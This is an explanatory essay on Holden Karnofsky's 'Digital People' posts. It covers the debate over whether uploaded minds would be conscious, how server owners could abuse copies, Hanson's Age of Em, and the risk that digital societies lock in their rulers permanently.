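# Holden Karnofsky's "Digital People" essays: control, lock-in and rights for uploaded minds

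## What are digital people, and would they be conscious?

A digital person is a hypothetical mind that runs on a computer, has the moral value of a human being and can do at least what humans can do. Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropist and writer, set out the idea in two companion posts on his blog Cold Takes on 27 July 2021. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes how such people could change the world, for better or for much worse. *Digital People FAQ* explains what digital people are and discusses whether anyone could make them and whether they would be conscious.

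Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities backed by good evidence, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and pandemic preparedness. In January 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife (Fortune, 2025). The page *Holden Karnofsky* from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff who works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits him with leading development of the policy's third version. He wrote the posts on digital people more than three years before joining Anthropic.

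The essays are part of a longer argument. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky argues that the 21st century could matter more than any other, because advanced AI could speed up science enough to bring a deeply unfamiliar future far sooner than most people imagine. The main essay on digital people is the third post, and it describes one concrete version of that future. Karnofsky chose digital people as the easiest case to imagine, but he thinks any technology that let someone duplicate human minds and control what they experience would have similar consequences. He drew much of the essay from *Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book-length forecast of a society of simulated brains.

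### What makes a person digital

The FAQ illustrates the idea with the video game Madden NFL 98, in which a character representing the football player Jerry Rice runs, catches and takes tackles more or less as Rice would. Karnofsky imagines the designers improving this character until he gives interviews to virtual reporters, jokes with his virtual children, files his virtual taxes and does everything else exactly as the real Rice would. According to Karnofsky, the simulation would then have a mind that works just like Rice's, and it would be a digital person.

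That last step gets little discussion. A program could in principle do everything Rice does while working quite differently inside, much as two calculators can reach the same sum by different methods. Karnofsky's arguments about consciousness depend on the inner workings matching as well.

A digital person could also act outside a game. He could sit in a virtual office with a virtual keyboard, answer email, make video calls and do most remote jobs, or he could pilot a robot. Karnofsky compares dealing with him to dealing with anyone you never meet in person.

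Mind uploading means scanning a human brain and running a simulation of it on a computer. An upload would be one kind of digital person, and Karnofsky mostly writes about uploads because they are the easiest to picture. His definition is wider, covering roughly any digital entity that has moral value and human rights and handles its surroundings with at least the skill and ingenuity of people today. Someone who understood both conditions well enough could design digital people without copying any brain, and he thinks it "reasonably likely" that they would soon be quite unlike us.

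This definition makes moral value a condition for being a digital person, so every digital person has it. The open question is whether a detailed simulation of a human being would qualify.

Three properties drive nearly everything Karnofsky predicts: people could copy digital people, run them at different speeds, and place them in any virtual environment.

Karnofsky introduced the idea of copying people in his previous post, *The Duplicator*, using a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. The machine instantly makes a second, fully grown copy of whoever walks in, with the same mental state. Karnofsky argues that it would make economic growth explosive, because more people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and higher output pays for more copies.

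Because digital people would be software, they might run thousands or millions of times faster than biological humans, or more slowly to save money. Karnofsky imagines someone who faces a hard problem, makes hundreds of copies of herself to try different approaches, and then makes many more copies of whichever one did best. A copy made for a single task could finish it at high speed, then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly so that it would cost little.

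The programmer of a virtual environment generates everything a digital person perceives there, including light and sound. A digital person would therefore never have to be hungry or ill, but whoever controls the environment would have almost unlimited power over the person inside it.

### Two arguments for consciousness

How much that power should worry us depends on whether digital people are conscious and can suffer from it. In the main essay, Karnofsky assumes that they are conscious and have human rights, and he refers readers who doubt this to the FAQ.

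Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a detailed digital copy of themselves who touches a virtual stove, receives signals that correspond to burning, cries out and jerks the hand away. He believes that the copy would feel pain, and that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a human would be just as conscious as the rest of us, for the same reason. He doesn't put a probability on this because he finds it unclear what the claim means, but he considers it the best conclusion that present philosophy of mind allows. He supports it with two thought experiments.

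In the neuron-replacement argument, an engineer rebuilds his brain piece by piece:

1. The engineer swaps one of Karnofsky's neurons for an electronic device that takes in the same signals and sends out the same signals, in exactly the same pattern.
2. Nothing changes in what his brain sends to his body, so his behavior stays the same.
3. The engineer repeats the swap until only digital neurons remain, and his behavior still stays the same.
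4. If he had noticed his experience growing dimmer along the way, the noticing could have changed his behavior. He might have remarked on it.
5. So at no stage did he notice any dimming.
6. The engineer takes the network of digital neurons out of his head and feeds it signals directly. It is now a simulation on a computer, and again he notices nothing.
7. Therefore the simulation is conscious.

Steps 1 to 6 show only that Karnofsky would notice nothing. To reach step 7, he also needs the premise that experience cannot disappear unnoticed. The philosopher Robert Long supplies an argument for this premise in *Digital people*, a reply to the FAQ. He traces the reasoning to David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the hurt in a pain) and restates it as a reduction to absurdity. If the finished simulation is not conscious, then consciousness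 vanished during the replacement, suddenly or gradually, while the man went on talking about his vivid experiences as if nothing had happened. This is supposed to be absurd because, on Long's reconstruction, we have no reason to expect experience and behavior to separate in this way. That is a judgment of plausibility, not a proof. Long notes that the argument also leaves open whether the simulation's experience would feel the same as the original's.

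The FAQ's other thought experiment is a conversation between Karnofsky and his digital copy. Long calls it the "parity of reasoning" argument:

1. The copy reasons exactly as Karnofsky does and has access to the same facts.
2. The copy insists that it is conscious. It goes on insisting after someone shows it that it runs on a computer, just as Karnofsky would in its place.
3. What leads Karnofsky to believe that he is conscious is the pattern of information processing in his brain. The material of his neurons plays no part.
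4. The copy runs the same pattern, so it has as much reason to believe itself conscious as he has.
5. Therefore he has no rational basis for trusting his own conclusion and rejecting the copy's.

This conclusion is about what we have reason to believe. If it is right, anyone who denies that the copy is conscious needs to explain how they know they are conscious themselves.

### Could silicon do what a neuron does?

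The neuron-replacement argument assumes a device that does everything a neuron does, but such a device may be impossible. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, argues that people find the swap easy to imagine because they picture neurons as switches, when neurons are living cells. Events inside a cell happen on the scale of nanometers, in water, amid what he calls (after the biophysicist Peter Hoffman) a molecular storm. Water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times per second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Neurons also respond to blood flow, exchange small molecules with their surroundings and regulate their own genes. They change a little every time they work, whereas engineers design computer parts to behave the same way every time.

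So the engineer in Karnofsky's story would fail at step 2. Godfrey-Smith writes that as the silicon parts accumulate, the patient's internal workings and behavior would both change more and more. He gives the same reply to Chalmers's related case of "dancing qualia," in which control of one body flips rapidly between a brain and an electronic backup. He argues that the flips would show up somewhere in the body's behavior.

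Godfrey-Smith calls his position a kind of functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what its parts do and how they interact, not in the material they are made of. He denies that his view relies on some special ingredient in living tissue. He thinks functionalists describe what the parts do too coarsely. A robot can perceive and learn, in a broad sense, and still lack the mass of fine-grained activity in a living brain. He concludes only that we have no reason to expect computers to have experience much like ours, and does not argue that they could have no experience at all.

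Long thinks this objection seriously damages Karnofsky's neuron-replacement argument but leaves his parity argument standing. Simulating a brain requires a program that models neurons in as much detail as turns out to matter, along with the blood, neurotransmitters and supporting glial cells. Unlike replacing a brain, it does not require silicon parts that behave like neurons. Godfrey-Smith himself allows that someone might model all this in a system built from scratch. A successful simulation would match the original brain's functions almost by definition, and the parity argument requires only that match. But no series of small swaps leads from a living brain to such a program, so Karnofsky can no longer appeal to what he would notice along the way.

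Long's defense seems right, but it gives Karnofsky less than he needs. Godfrey-Smith allows that a computer could model living activity, but he does not say that the model would be conscious, and he holds that whatever duplicates a human mind must include living activity. A program that models how a cell takes in energy and repairs itself does neither. The dispute is over whether the modeled version performs the same function, and that cannot be settled "by definition."

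Someone who thinks consciousness requires biology can even grant that the copy matches Karnofsky in every thought and word. On this view, Karnofsky has experiences and his copy does not, though the copy reports having them. This person would reject the parity argument's third premise, since Karnofsky's belief that he is conscious may be true because of his living tissue, not an abstract pattern. Karnofsky finds this incredible because the copy would form the same belief by the same steps, but his opponent never treated that belief as evidence of consciousness.

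The dispute has continued since Karnofsky wrote. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort 14 objections to consciousness in digital systems by how much each would prove if it succeeded. They class Godfrey-Smith's as a practical challenge, one that would make digital consciousness hard to achieve but not impossible. They also describe a stronger version from the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that what neurons do depends on what they are made of because of the laws of nature, not just the limits of engineering.

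Other objections on their list challenge the consciousness of uploads more directly. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system, so two machines that compute the same function can differ in how conscious they are. Some of the theory's supporters conclude that an ordinary digital computer could not be conscious, whatever program it runs. If they are right, a flawless simulation of Karnofsky would not be conscious, even though it would argue for its own consciousness as well as he does. Another objection is that consciousness needs analog processing. Campero and colleagues point out that, if so, no digital upload could preserve it. The four disagree among themselves about how strong these arguments are, and they advise readers to spread their confidence across the possibilities, which is sound advice here too.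 Karnofsky's argument is good for readers who already accept functionalism, but much weaker for others.

### How many philosophers agree?

Karnofsky expected his view to be "fairly common, though not universal" among philosophers of mind. He based this on an earlier PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 56.5 percent endorsed physicalism, roughly the view that the mind is physical, and 27.1 percent rejected it. He guessed that the vast majority of physicalists would accept that a detailed enough simulation of a human is conscious, and that some philosophers who reject physicalism would too, as Chalmers does.

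PhilPapers had asked philosophers more specific questions in a late 2020 survey, which 1,785 of them completed. On consciousness, 33.0 percent accepted or leaned toward functionalism, making it the most popular answer but not a majority view. Identity theory, which equates conscious states with physical states of the brain and so fits poorly with conscious software, drew 13.3 percent. When the survey asked which groups have at least some conscious members, 39.2 percent included future AI systems and 26.8 percent ruled them out. These results support "fairly common". "The vast majority" of physicalists seems optimistic, although no question asked whether a simulated human would be conscious, and the respondents came from every branch of philosophy.

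A question about mind uploading addressed personal identity, meaning whether the person who wakes up on the computer is the same person who was scanned. Asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 27.5 percent called it survival and 54.2 percent called it death. This result is weaker evidence against Karnofsky than it looks, because a philosopher can think that the upload is fully conscious, deserves every human right, and is somebody else. Some who answered "death" may have thought that nobody would wake up at all, but the figures don't separate the two groups. Asked whether a digital copy of him would be him, Karnofsky answers, "Sort of, but it doesn't really matter much," because a world full of digital people would be just as strange either way.

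Karnofsky also considers what would follow if he is wrong and digital people would not be conscious. Most of his forecast would stay the same. Digital people could still be enormously productive, and studying them would still teach us about human behavior. They would believe they were conscious, because the people they simulate do. They could still spread through space and set up societies that resist all change, and their numbers would let them decide what life is like for biological humans. But there would be no reason to protect digital people for their own sake. Karnofsky accepts that the stakes would then be lower, though still high.

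### Could anyone build them, and would anyone want to?

Karnofsky acknowledged in 2021 that nobody could yet make a digital person, but he was willing to bet that it would one day be possible, at least by mind uploading, if technology keeps advancing and humanity survives. He divides the work into four parts: neuroscientists must observe brains thoroughly enough to work out which details matter; programmers must write software that simulates those details; someone must run the software; and the simulated person needs a virtual body and surroundings, which could be as simple as a way to talk, read and type. He expects the neuroscience to be the hard part and calls it "potentially a very long road, but not an endless one."

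Enough computing power might already have existed in 2021. Karnofsky cites a report whose best guess is that reproducing a brain's input and output takes about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly ten times what a $10,000 computer could manage that year. The report's high estimate is 10<sup>22</sup>, which would have cost around $1 trillion. This range matters more than he acknowledges. The lower figure assumes that a simulation can leave out most of the biology, but Long's answer to Godfrey-Smith was to include it. The more detail a simulation needs to be conscious, the closer its cost gets to that of the high estimate.

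Karnofsky saw no good way to forecast when neuroscience would be advanced enough to create digital people, and he thought it was nowhere near that point. He still thought they might be possible within decades, because if AI systems came to do much of the work of science, they could rapidly advance neuroscience along with other fields.

That order of events creates a difficulty, which Long raises in what he calls free-form speculation. If AI is already good enough to work out how to simulate a brain, there may be little reason to simulate brains to get work done. An emulation has to simulate neurons and glial cells even for a simple task like answering an email. An AI designed for the task, which need not resemble a human, would probably do it more cheaply and be less likely to be conscious. Karnofsky would presumably reply that digital people need not resemble us, and he does allow for a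 future in which the capable systems feel nothing and the conscious ones have few skills. But the economic boom would then come from the AI systems, and the arguments from neurons and copies, which concern simulated humans, would be of little help in judging whether those systems matter morally.

Long's doubt is about labor. He grants that people might still want human simulations to escape death or to study human behavior. Neither use needs a large market. One successful scan would be enough, since anyone who held the file could run it again.

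## What could the owner of a server do to the people running on it?

Anyone with a digital person's file and a computer to run it on would have more power over her than a jailer has over a prisoner. The controller, meaning whoever can decide what runs on the computer, also controls everything she perceives, so she can't check the date, who is speaking, or whether anybody outside knows she exists. He can pause her without her noticing a gap. He can also copy her, delete her, or reset her to an earlier saved state, and a reset erases everything she has learned since, including any reason to distrust him.

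The owner's power is limited if he doesn't understand the minds he runs. Karnofsky points out in a footnote to *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* that people might be able to simulate a brain without knowing how to make the simulated person more charming, for example. This gives digital people only some protection, because an owner who can't edit a mind can still copy it many times, treat each copy differently and keep the one he likes.

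### The server-owner rule

Karnofsky imagines a world with the rule "Whoever owns a server can run whatever they want on it," including copies of other people. Both the main essay and the *Digital People FAQ* use this rule to show how quickly things could go wrong without good regulation. He expects people would experiment on copies, force them to work, and release copies publicly, so that anyone with a server could make and abuse more.

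In Karnofsky's example, people experiment on copies of themselves. Someone might feel entitled to do this because he agreed to it in advance, but he agreed to an experiment that only his copy would have to go through.

An owner could force a person to work without chains or guards, by keeping her in an empty room until she gave in or resetting her each time she refused. Publicly releasing a person's file seems to me the worst of these abuses, because nobody could undo it. Once thousands of strangers have the file, any of them can start a new copy in private, and rescuing one copy does nothing for the others.

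To illustrate such a world, Karnofsky links to a very short story he calls "recommended, but chilling." It appears to be "Lena," by the British writer Sam Hughes, who publishes as qntm. The story is written in the style of a Wikipedia article about the first brain scan, MMAcevedo. *A Literary Analysis of "Lena" from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) describes how the story follows the scan from its rise in popularity in 2031, through its overuse, to its obsolescence after the 22nd century. Fiction can't tell us how people would really behave, but "Lena" makes it easy to picture a man's mind becoming a standard piece of software and hardly anyone finding this odd.

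### Good experiments and bad ones

Karnofsky also has high hopes for copying, especially in social science. Someone wondering whether meditation would help her could have a copy meditate for several years, perhaps at high speed, and see the results. Researchers could pay New Yorkers to make copies who move to Chicago. Each pair would start out identical, so the comparison would be far cleaner than any that social scientists can make today. A Chicago copy who regretted the move could choose to replace itself with another copy of the New Yorker who stayed.

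People could test themselves for prejudice in a similar way. Their copies would hear the same argument from speakers who appeared to differ in race or gender, and any difference in the copies' conclusions would reveal a bias. Even in this hopeful version, some volunteers could be under pressure. Karnofsky adds that people who disliked the idea might have to do it anyway, because others could ask them for the data.

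Each of these uses becomes an abuse if the copy hasn't agreed to it. An owner could hold a copy captive in the meditation trial for what it experiences as years, while only an afternoon might pass in the outside world. The owner could use the test for bias to find out which speaker and wording would persuade a particular person. The owner could also produce servants by copying only the most obedient version, just as Karnofsky's problem-solver copies only the most successful one.

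Karnofsky's condition for experiments on copies is informed consent. He sees the potential for "an enormous amount of abuse" if people don't protect it well enough, but hopes that with enough protection experiments would mainly help people learn. He thinks a copy might cooperate willingly because it shares the goal, as he says he would if a copy of himself wanted to learn about meditation. It might also want a reward, such as a pleasant retirement afterwards. Or it might regard itself and the original as one person, or at least care a lot about someone so similar. The original can estimate whether her copy will agree by examining her own state of mind beforehand, since the copy will start out in the same state.

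This is plausible for meditation but less so for chores, since a person who makes a copy to avoid a job will probably not enjoy waking up as the copy. Karnofsky takes up this harder case in the second of his two sketches. You order a temporary copy to help you meet a deadline, only half listening while the company explains the procedure, and wake up in a hotel room as the copy. Your original appears on a video call and asks you to write half a report, after which you will go to sleep and not wake up.

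The original has notes from the company. He argues that this is no different from an ordinary night's sleep, reminds you that people are counting on you, and mentions a dinner reservation. He says that if you refuse, you will spend the day in the hotel and come to the same end. When you still refuse, he offers a slow retirement. Finally he admits that you could continue at normal speed as something like his identical twin, as long as neither of you ever makes a temporary copy again.

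Karnofsky wrote the sketch to make cooperation easier to imagine, and he says the company would ideally require consultations beforehand. I find it more worrying than he seems to. The copy learns of each better offer only after turning down a worse one, and its original is reading from a script that the company could refine over thousands of such conversations.

### A hundred chances to get a yes

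Some simple arithmetic shows how much repetition could help a controller. The numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from Karnofsky.

Suppose a controller wants a digital person to agree to something that she would normally refuse. He starts a fresh copy of her from the same saved state for each attempt, so no copy remembers the earlier ones, and he varies the argument each time. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, independently of the rest. The chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

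1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.4%.

Fourteen attempts would give the server's owner a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one person to agree. He could then delete everyone who refused and make as many copies as he likes of someone who agreed.

An inspector who interviewed one of these copies would meet an adult who understood the proposal and sincerely accepted it. But the inspector could learn almost nothing from her agreement about whether the proposal was acceptable to her before the controller's first attempt. Consent normally protects people because a refusal ends the matter, but here the controller can try again with another copy, using only a little more computing time. Consent could still be a safeguard if somebody limited the number of attempts and recorded them all. For her consent to be informed, the copy would also need to know how many earlier copies had refused.

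The independence assumption is doubtful, because the copies start out identical, so one copy's refusal is evidence that the others will refuse too. At the extreme, 5% might mean that one person in twenty would agree however the controller put the proposal, and the others never would. Then 100 attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one. Or suppose that half of all people would never agree, while the other half have a 10% chance of giving in at each attempt. A single attempt still succeeds 5% of the time, but 100 attempts succeed only about half the time, because a firm enough principle protects those who have one.

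The attempts may also depend on each other in ways that help the controller. He learns from each refusal, so his later attempts may be better than his first. If the simulation is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same result, he needs to find a winning argument only once. He can then replay it to new copies and get the same yes every time. Extra attempts can never lower his chances, but because they may not be independent, the 99.4% is not a forecast.

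### When people control their own environment

The power to decide what reaches a mind could also do a great deal of good. Today cancer hurts people even though no one involved wants it to. Karnofsky points out that digital people who controlled their own surroundings, or had someone looking out for them, could be free of hunger, disease and debilitating pain. They could prevent physical violence by building an environment that can't transmit the signals for a punch or a gunshot. They could also eat whatever they liked, visit outer space or try living in another body.

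Karnofsky notes that digital people would still have one need, computing power. This leaves them dependent on whoever runs the server. An owner who can't physically hurt them inside the environment can still threaten to switch the environment off.

### Copied workers in The Age of Em

Karnofsky's main inspiration was *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), which describes what would happen if most people had to earn the computing power they run on. The book assumes that brain emulations, or "ems," become cheap while markets stay competitive and lightly regulated. An employer who needs a thousand workers can train one and copy it. Hanson argues that by the time about a thousand scanned humans are competing for jobs, almost all wages will have fallen to no more than roughly four times the cost of the hardware and utilities an em needs. Ems might work 12 hours of each day they experience. Short-lived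 copies called "spurs" do most of the work, then end or retire when their task is over.

Hanson thinks such lives could be good. According to the book's summary, "to most ems, it seems good to be an em." The ems are poor, but they need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or unexpected death, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds where nobody can attack them. They regard the end of a spur as a part of their life they choose not to remember, rather than as a death.

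However, employers would have selected those ems by copying people who liked the arrangement. Their contentment might be real, but it raises the same difficulty as the yes from the hundredth copy. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a case based on Hanson's ideas. One em takes a vacation every day. Each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation and cheerfully does a full day's work.

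Most of Hanson's ems fear "mind theft," because a thief could torture or enslave them. They also agree to spend some time in simulations they can't tell from reality, so an em in an unusual situation suspects a test and stays loyal. Under the server-owner rule, an owner could run such tests without anyone's agreement.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks the book is much too optimistic about how ems would live. He asks why their creators wouldn't threaten them with hunger and pain, even if ems need never suffer either. Employers today avoid hurting workers because the workers would quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists didn't have that option, and fear motivated them very well.

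In a follow-up post, Caplan (2016) predicts that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves. He argues that most humans would not see ems as human, so ems wouldn't count as human under the law either, and humans would decide whom to copy and into what circumstances. He thinks the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner doesn't know how much the worker can do. Copying solves that problem, because the owner can give a few dozen copies "life-or-death incentives to excel", see what they achieve, and then threaten all the others with horrible pain if they do less. Caplan isn't troubled by this, because he doubts that ems would be conscious. If they would be, as Karnofsky believes, Caplan is predicting a catastrophe.

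In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labor. He argues that ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody thinks torture would improve their work. In *The Future of Slavery*, he adds that slaves were usually a minority of the population even where slavery was common. Hanson's book also argues that slavery would bring little profit, since a free em already works for little more than its running costs. But he concedes that if the law allowed slavery, a single enslaved em could supply enough copies to fill a whole sector.

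I think Hanson has the better argument about skilled work, but his reply covers only owners who want to make money, not those who want to run experiments or simply enjoy cruelty. Such owners may matter more than the book suggests, because Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, and that now looks wrong. If AI systems do most of the work, employers will have less reason to enslave digital people but also less reason to keep them happy, and a larger share of owners will have motives other than profit.

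### Changing what people want

Alexander worries most about the editing of minds. Hanson expects ems to allow a limited set of useful mental "tweaks," and Alexander imagines one that gives employers a switch for their workers' reward centers, the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and motivation. He considers this more abject than slavery, because a slave can at least wish to be elsewhere, while these workers might never want to think about anything except the task in front of them.

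Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, three philosophers who study digital minds, share the concern. They use "digital mind" for any conscious individual that runs on an inorganic computer, including conscious uploads. They warn that if people come to see such minds as like background characters in a video game, people might deceive, copy, modify, coerce and destroy them in ways that would gravely violate rights if done to humans. Sympathy might not prevent this, since factory farming emerged even though people care about animals.

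Mogensen and colleagues also describe a mind whose captors repeatedly alter its personality and memory until its main goal in life is to do whatever they want. They think it could be very seriously wronged even if it suffered little, but they admit that it is hard to explain why creating a being who is truly happy to serve would be wrong. The wrong seems easier to explain for an upload, because turning an upload into a contented servant takes away the plans of an existing person, which building a servant from scratch does not do.

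## Could a government of digital people make itself permanent?

An owner who can reset one person can also reset a whole society. Karnofsky fears that rulers could use this power to bring about "lock-in," in which key features of a society, such as who governs or which ideology dominates, stay fixed indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years. Digital people need not age or die, and their surroundings need not wear out, so nothing in their world would have to change while the server kept running. A programmer could go further and design the environment to prevent change. He describes how this might happen:

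1. A community of digital people forms its own government, either by getting the consent of its old government or by overpowering it.
2. The new government turns authoritarian and repeals basic human rights.
3. Its leader wants to stay in power forever, or wants a favored ideology to.
4. The regime gets hold of the environment's source code and rewrites it, or uses robots to alter the server physically. From then on, certain facts can't change, including who is in charge.
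5. Whenever one of these facts is about to change, the software blocks the action or resets everything and everyone to an earlier state.

After a reset, the rebels would have forgotten their uprising but not their grievances, so they might well rebel again, and the software would reset them again. Such a regime could survive without persuading anyone, while its subjects repeatedly relived the same years.

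Step 5 is harder than it sounds, because the software has to detect when power is about to change hands. It could easily check who holds the title of president, but a president can keep the title while his ministers make all the decisions. Detecting that would require something like political judgment.

People outside could still destroy, hack or reprogram the server. Karnofsky worries that, after a long period of population growth and space settlement, the server might be light-years from anyone who wanted to. Suppose the nearest sympathizers are ten light-years away. A call for help would take ten years to reach them, and their ship would need at least ten more to arrive. If the digital people ran at a thousand times human speed, they would wait at least 20,000 years by their own clocks, assuming the ruler let the call go out at all. The early years matter most because rescue would be much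 easier while the servers were still on Earth.

The same software could also protect people. Karnofsky suggests using it to ensure that no dictator ever takes power, or that certain basic rights always hold. He thinks a civilization that became fair, prosperous and committed to freedom could stay that way for a very long time. But a society that locks in its rules early also locks in any mistakes in them, and software that stops dictators might also stop a reformer whose ideas alarmed the programmers. Karnofsky warns against hasty lock-in for similar reasons, and hopes for a lot of patience and accumulated wisdom first.

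### Why no dictatorship has lasted forever

On 11 November 2021 Karnofsky published *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, in which he calls his earlier discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and acknowledges that no in-depth report supports it. He asks why the emperors and dictators who wanted to freeze their societies never managed it, and lists five causes of change that technology might remove:

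- Rulers die, and a lot changes when they hand power to children or allies. Digital rulers need not die.
- New generations replace old ones and bring different values. A population that doesn't age, and has already filled the space available to it, might hardly change.
- Societies are disorderly, and no government can watch everything. Whoever controls a server could, and rulers could copy themselves to serve as monitors and enforcers.
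- Natural events such as climate shifts and shortages upset societies. Digital people need few resources and might not run low for billions of years.
- Most governments today are looking for improvements. Once there is little left to improve, more of them may prefer to keep things as they are.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) reports conflicting evidence on how much the deaths of rulers contribute to political change. Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging, which does little to protect a ruler from a coup.

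Karnofsky is less confident that technology would end competition between societies. A government with complete control at home can still lose a war, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years.

### Would a frozen society lose to its rivals?

Hanson's critique, *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021), centers on competition. He published it on his blog, Overcoming Bias, on the same day as Karnofsky's essay. Hanson argues that governments fall when enough of the people with military power coordinate a rebellion. Totalitarian rulers try to prevent this by controlling schools and news and by hiding spies among the population. These measures use a lot of resources, so rulers who rely on them tend to lose to societies that don't. Contact with foreigners makes rebellion even harder to prevent, because people can escape, plot with outsiders, or learn how much better life is elsewhere.

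Hanson also thinks Karnofsky treats the virtual world as an afterlife, cut off from the work of keeping it running. In the competitive economy of *The Age of Em*, the ems would write the code, build the computers and supply the power and cooling. Resetting them would be "crazy expensive," because copies from generations ago would know only the equipment and organizations of their own day. He also does not think that reading ems' surface thoughts would help a ruler much more than listening to everything they say. Rebels could speak indirectly, and some enforcers would be lazy, corrupt or rebellious themselves.

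Hanson makes exceptions for a world government, which has no outside rivals, and for places where defense takes far fewer resources than attack. Regimes there could afford even extremely expensive methods of control, and he says he worries about these cases. He also expects most ems to live in one or a few big cities, which would make a world government more likely.

Karnofsky mentions a brief exchange in the comments under Hanson's post. In unsigned replies that appear to be his, he concedes that the full reset is an extreme case meant to guide intuition. He suggests a less drastic version that resets people's minds but preserves chosen information, such as research results. This only partly answers Hanson, who argues that much of the knowledge needed for work is in workers' minds. An engineer whose memories stopped two centuries ago could read the manual for a new machine, but she and all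 her colleagues would have to learn their jobs again.

Karnofsky's other reply is stronger. He says he would be much more worried about lock-in if there were a world government, a few closely coordinated governments, or space settlements that were easy to defend. These are close to Hanson's exceptions, so the two mainly disagree about how likely these conditions are. In the November post, Karnofsky gives reasons to take them seriously. Whoever first builds AI that automates scientific research might turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress, and then face no serious rival. Knowing this, the major powers might agree in advance to divide the galaxy and leave each other alone. Or settlements might turn out to be easier to defend than to attack.

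The cost of control is also uncertain. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that in 2022 about $10 an hour could rent as much computing power as a human brain has, or perhaps more. At that price, a full-time AI guard would cost $87,600 a year. They estimate that computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If that continued for two more decades, the guard might cost between $1 and $2,400 a year. This is cheap if the people under surveillance are biological humans in a rich economy. But a guard as capable as a digital person might need about as much computing power as that person, so giving everyone a full-time guard would roughly double the cost of running the population. This would put the regime at a serious disadvantage against a rival that left its people unguarded. The regime could save money by using simpler software and checking people at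 random, but it might then miss a conspiracy.

Hanson's objection is also weaker if AI systems do most of the work, because the regime could then reset its citizens without setting back the economy. The citizens would cost money to run and bring no economic return, but a rich enough ruler might accept that.

Information from outside might weaken a dictatorship even without a war. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* describes the hope that tools such as ChatGPT and Claude will empower citizens because they are hard to censor. That hope depends on citizens reaching a system their government doesn't control, and in a sealed virtual environment the regime would decide which signals got in. But if its people had to trade with outsiders, they would need some contact, and Hanson's argument would apply again.

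Karnofsky distinguishes three kinds of long-run future. In "full discretionary lock-in," governments make permanent whatever features of their societies they choose. In "predictable competitive dynamics," competition continues but leads to much the same result everywhere, as the most productive and aggressive digital beings fill the galaxy and do little but pursue resources. He thinks Hanson's picture implies this outcome. In "true dynamism," the future remains open, perhaps because people deliberately prevented the other two outcomes.

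He argues that if this century decides between these futures, it could be the most important of all. He also says he is far from confident in this reasoning, and that most of his series does not depend on it. Even if nothing became permanent, this could be the last chance for humans to shape the transition to a world run by something very unlike them.

In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson criticizes people who claim to care about the distant future but assume someone can control competition. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the next year but may not survive for decades. One commenter replied that, if competition is strong, the world will end up in much the same state whatever we do now, so we should concentrate on possible worlds where it is weak. That is a good reason to study lock-in even if Hanson is probably right, though it isn't evidence that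 lock-in will happen.

### Do locked societies ever reopen?

Karnofsky argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time. An open society remains at risk of lock-in for as long as it lasts, whereas a government that wants lock-in could make itself permanent within a few years. Because digital people could run very fast, they might live through a great deal of history before this century ends.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the force of this. Suppose an open society has a 0.1% chance of becoming locked in each century. Its chance of still being open after a million years, or 10,000 centuries, is

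0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000.

This result assumes that the risk of becoming locked never falls. If it were 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, the total chance of ever becoming locked would be only about 2%. The result also assumes that locked societies never reopen, though the rivals and invaders Hanson describes might reopen them. With a 0.01% chance of reopening per century, a society would eventually spend about 91% of its time locked. If locked societies reopened as often as open ones locked, it would spend half.

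Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the same argument as Karnofsky, but they add that if the risk of lock-in becomes tiny and stays tiny forever, something must be keeping it that way, so at least one feature of the society is already stable. A society that wants to stay open indefinitely may therefore need a small amount of lock-in, such as a permanent ban on dictatorship. They suggest making institutions resist all change except what comes through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection.

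### Storing a ruler's wishes for a billion years

In December 2022 Karnofsky added a link to further analysis, *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, which the research organization Forethought released on its site in October 2023. Karnofsky had already relied on informal notes that Riedel, a physicist, wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, so the analysis isn't a fully independent check on his view. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that AGI would make lasting institutions technically feasible, and says much less about whether anyone would build them. Such an institution would have to preserve its values, carry them out, and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

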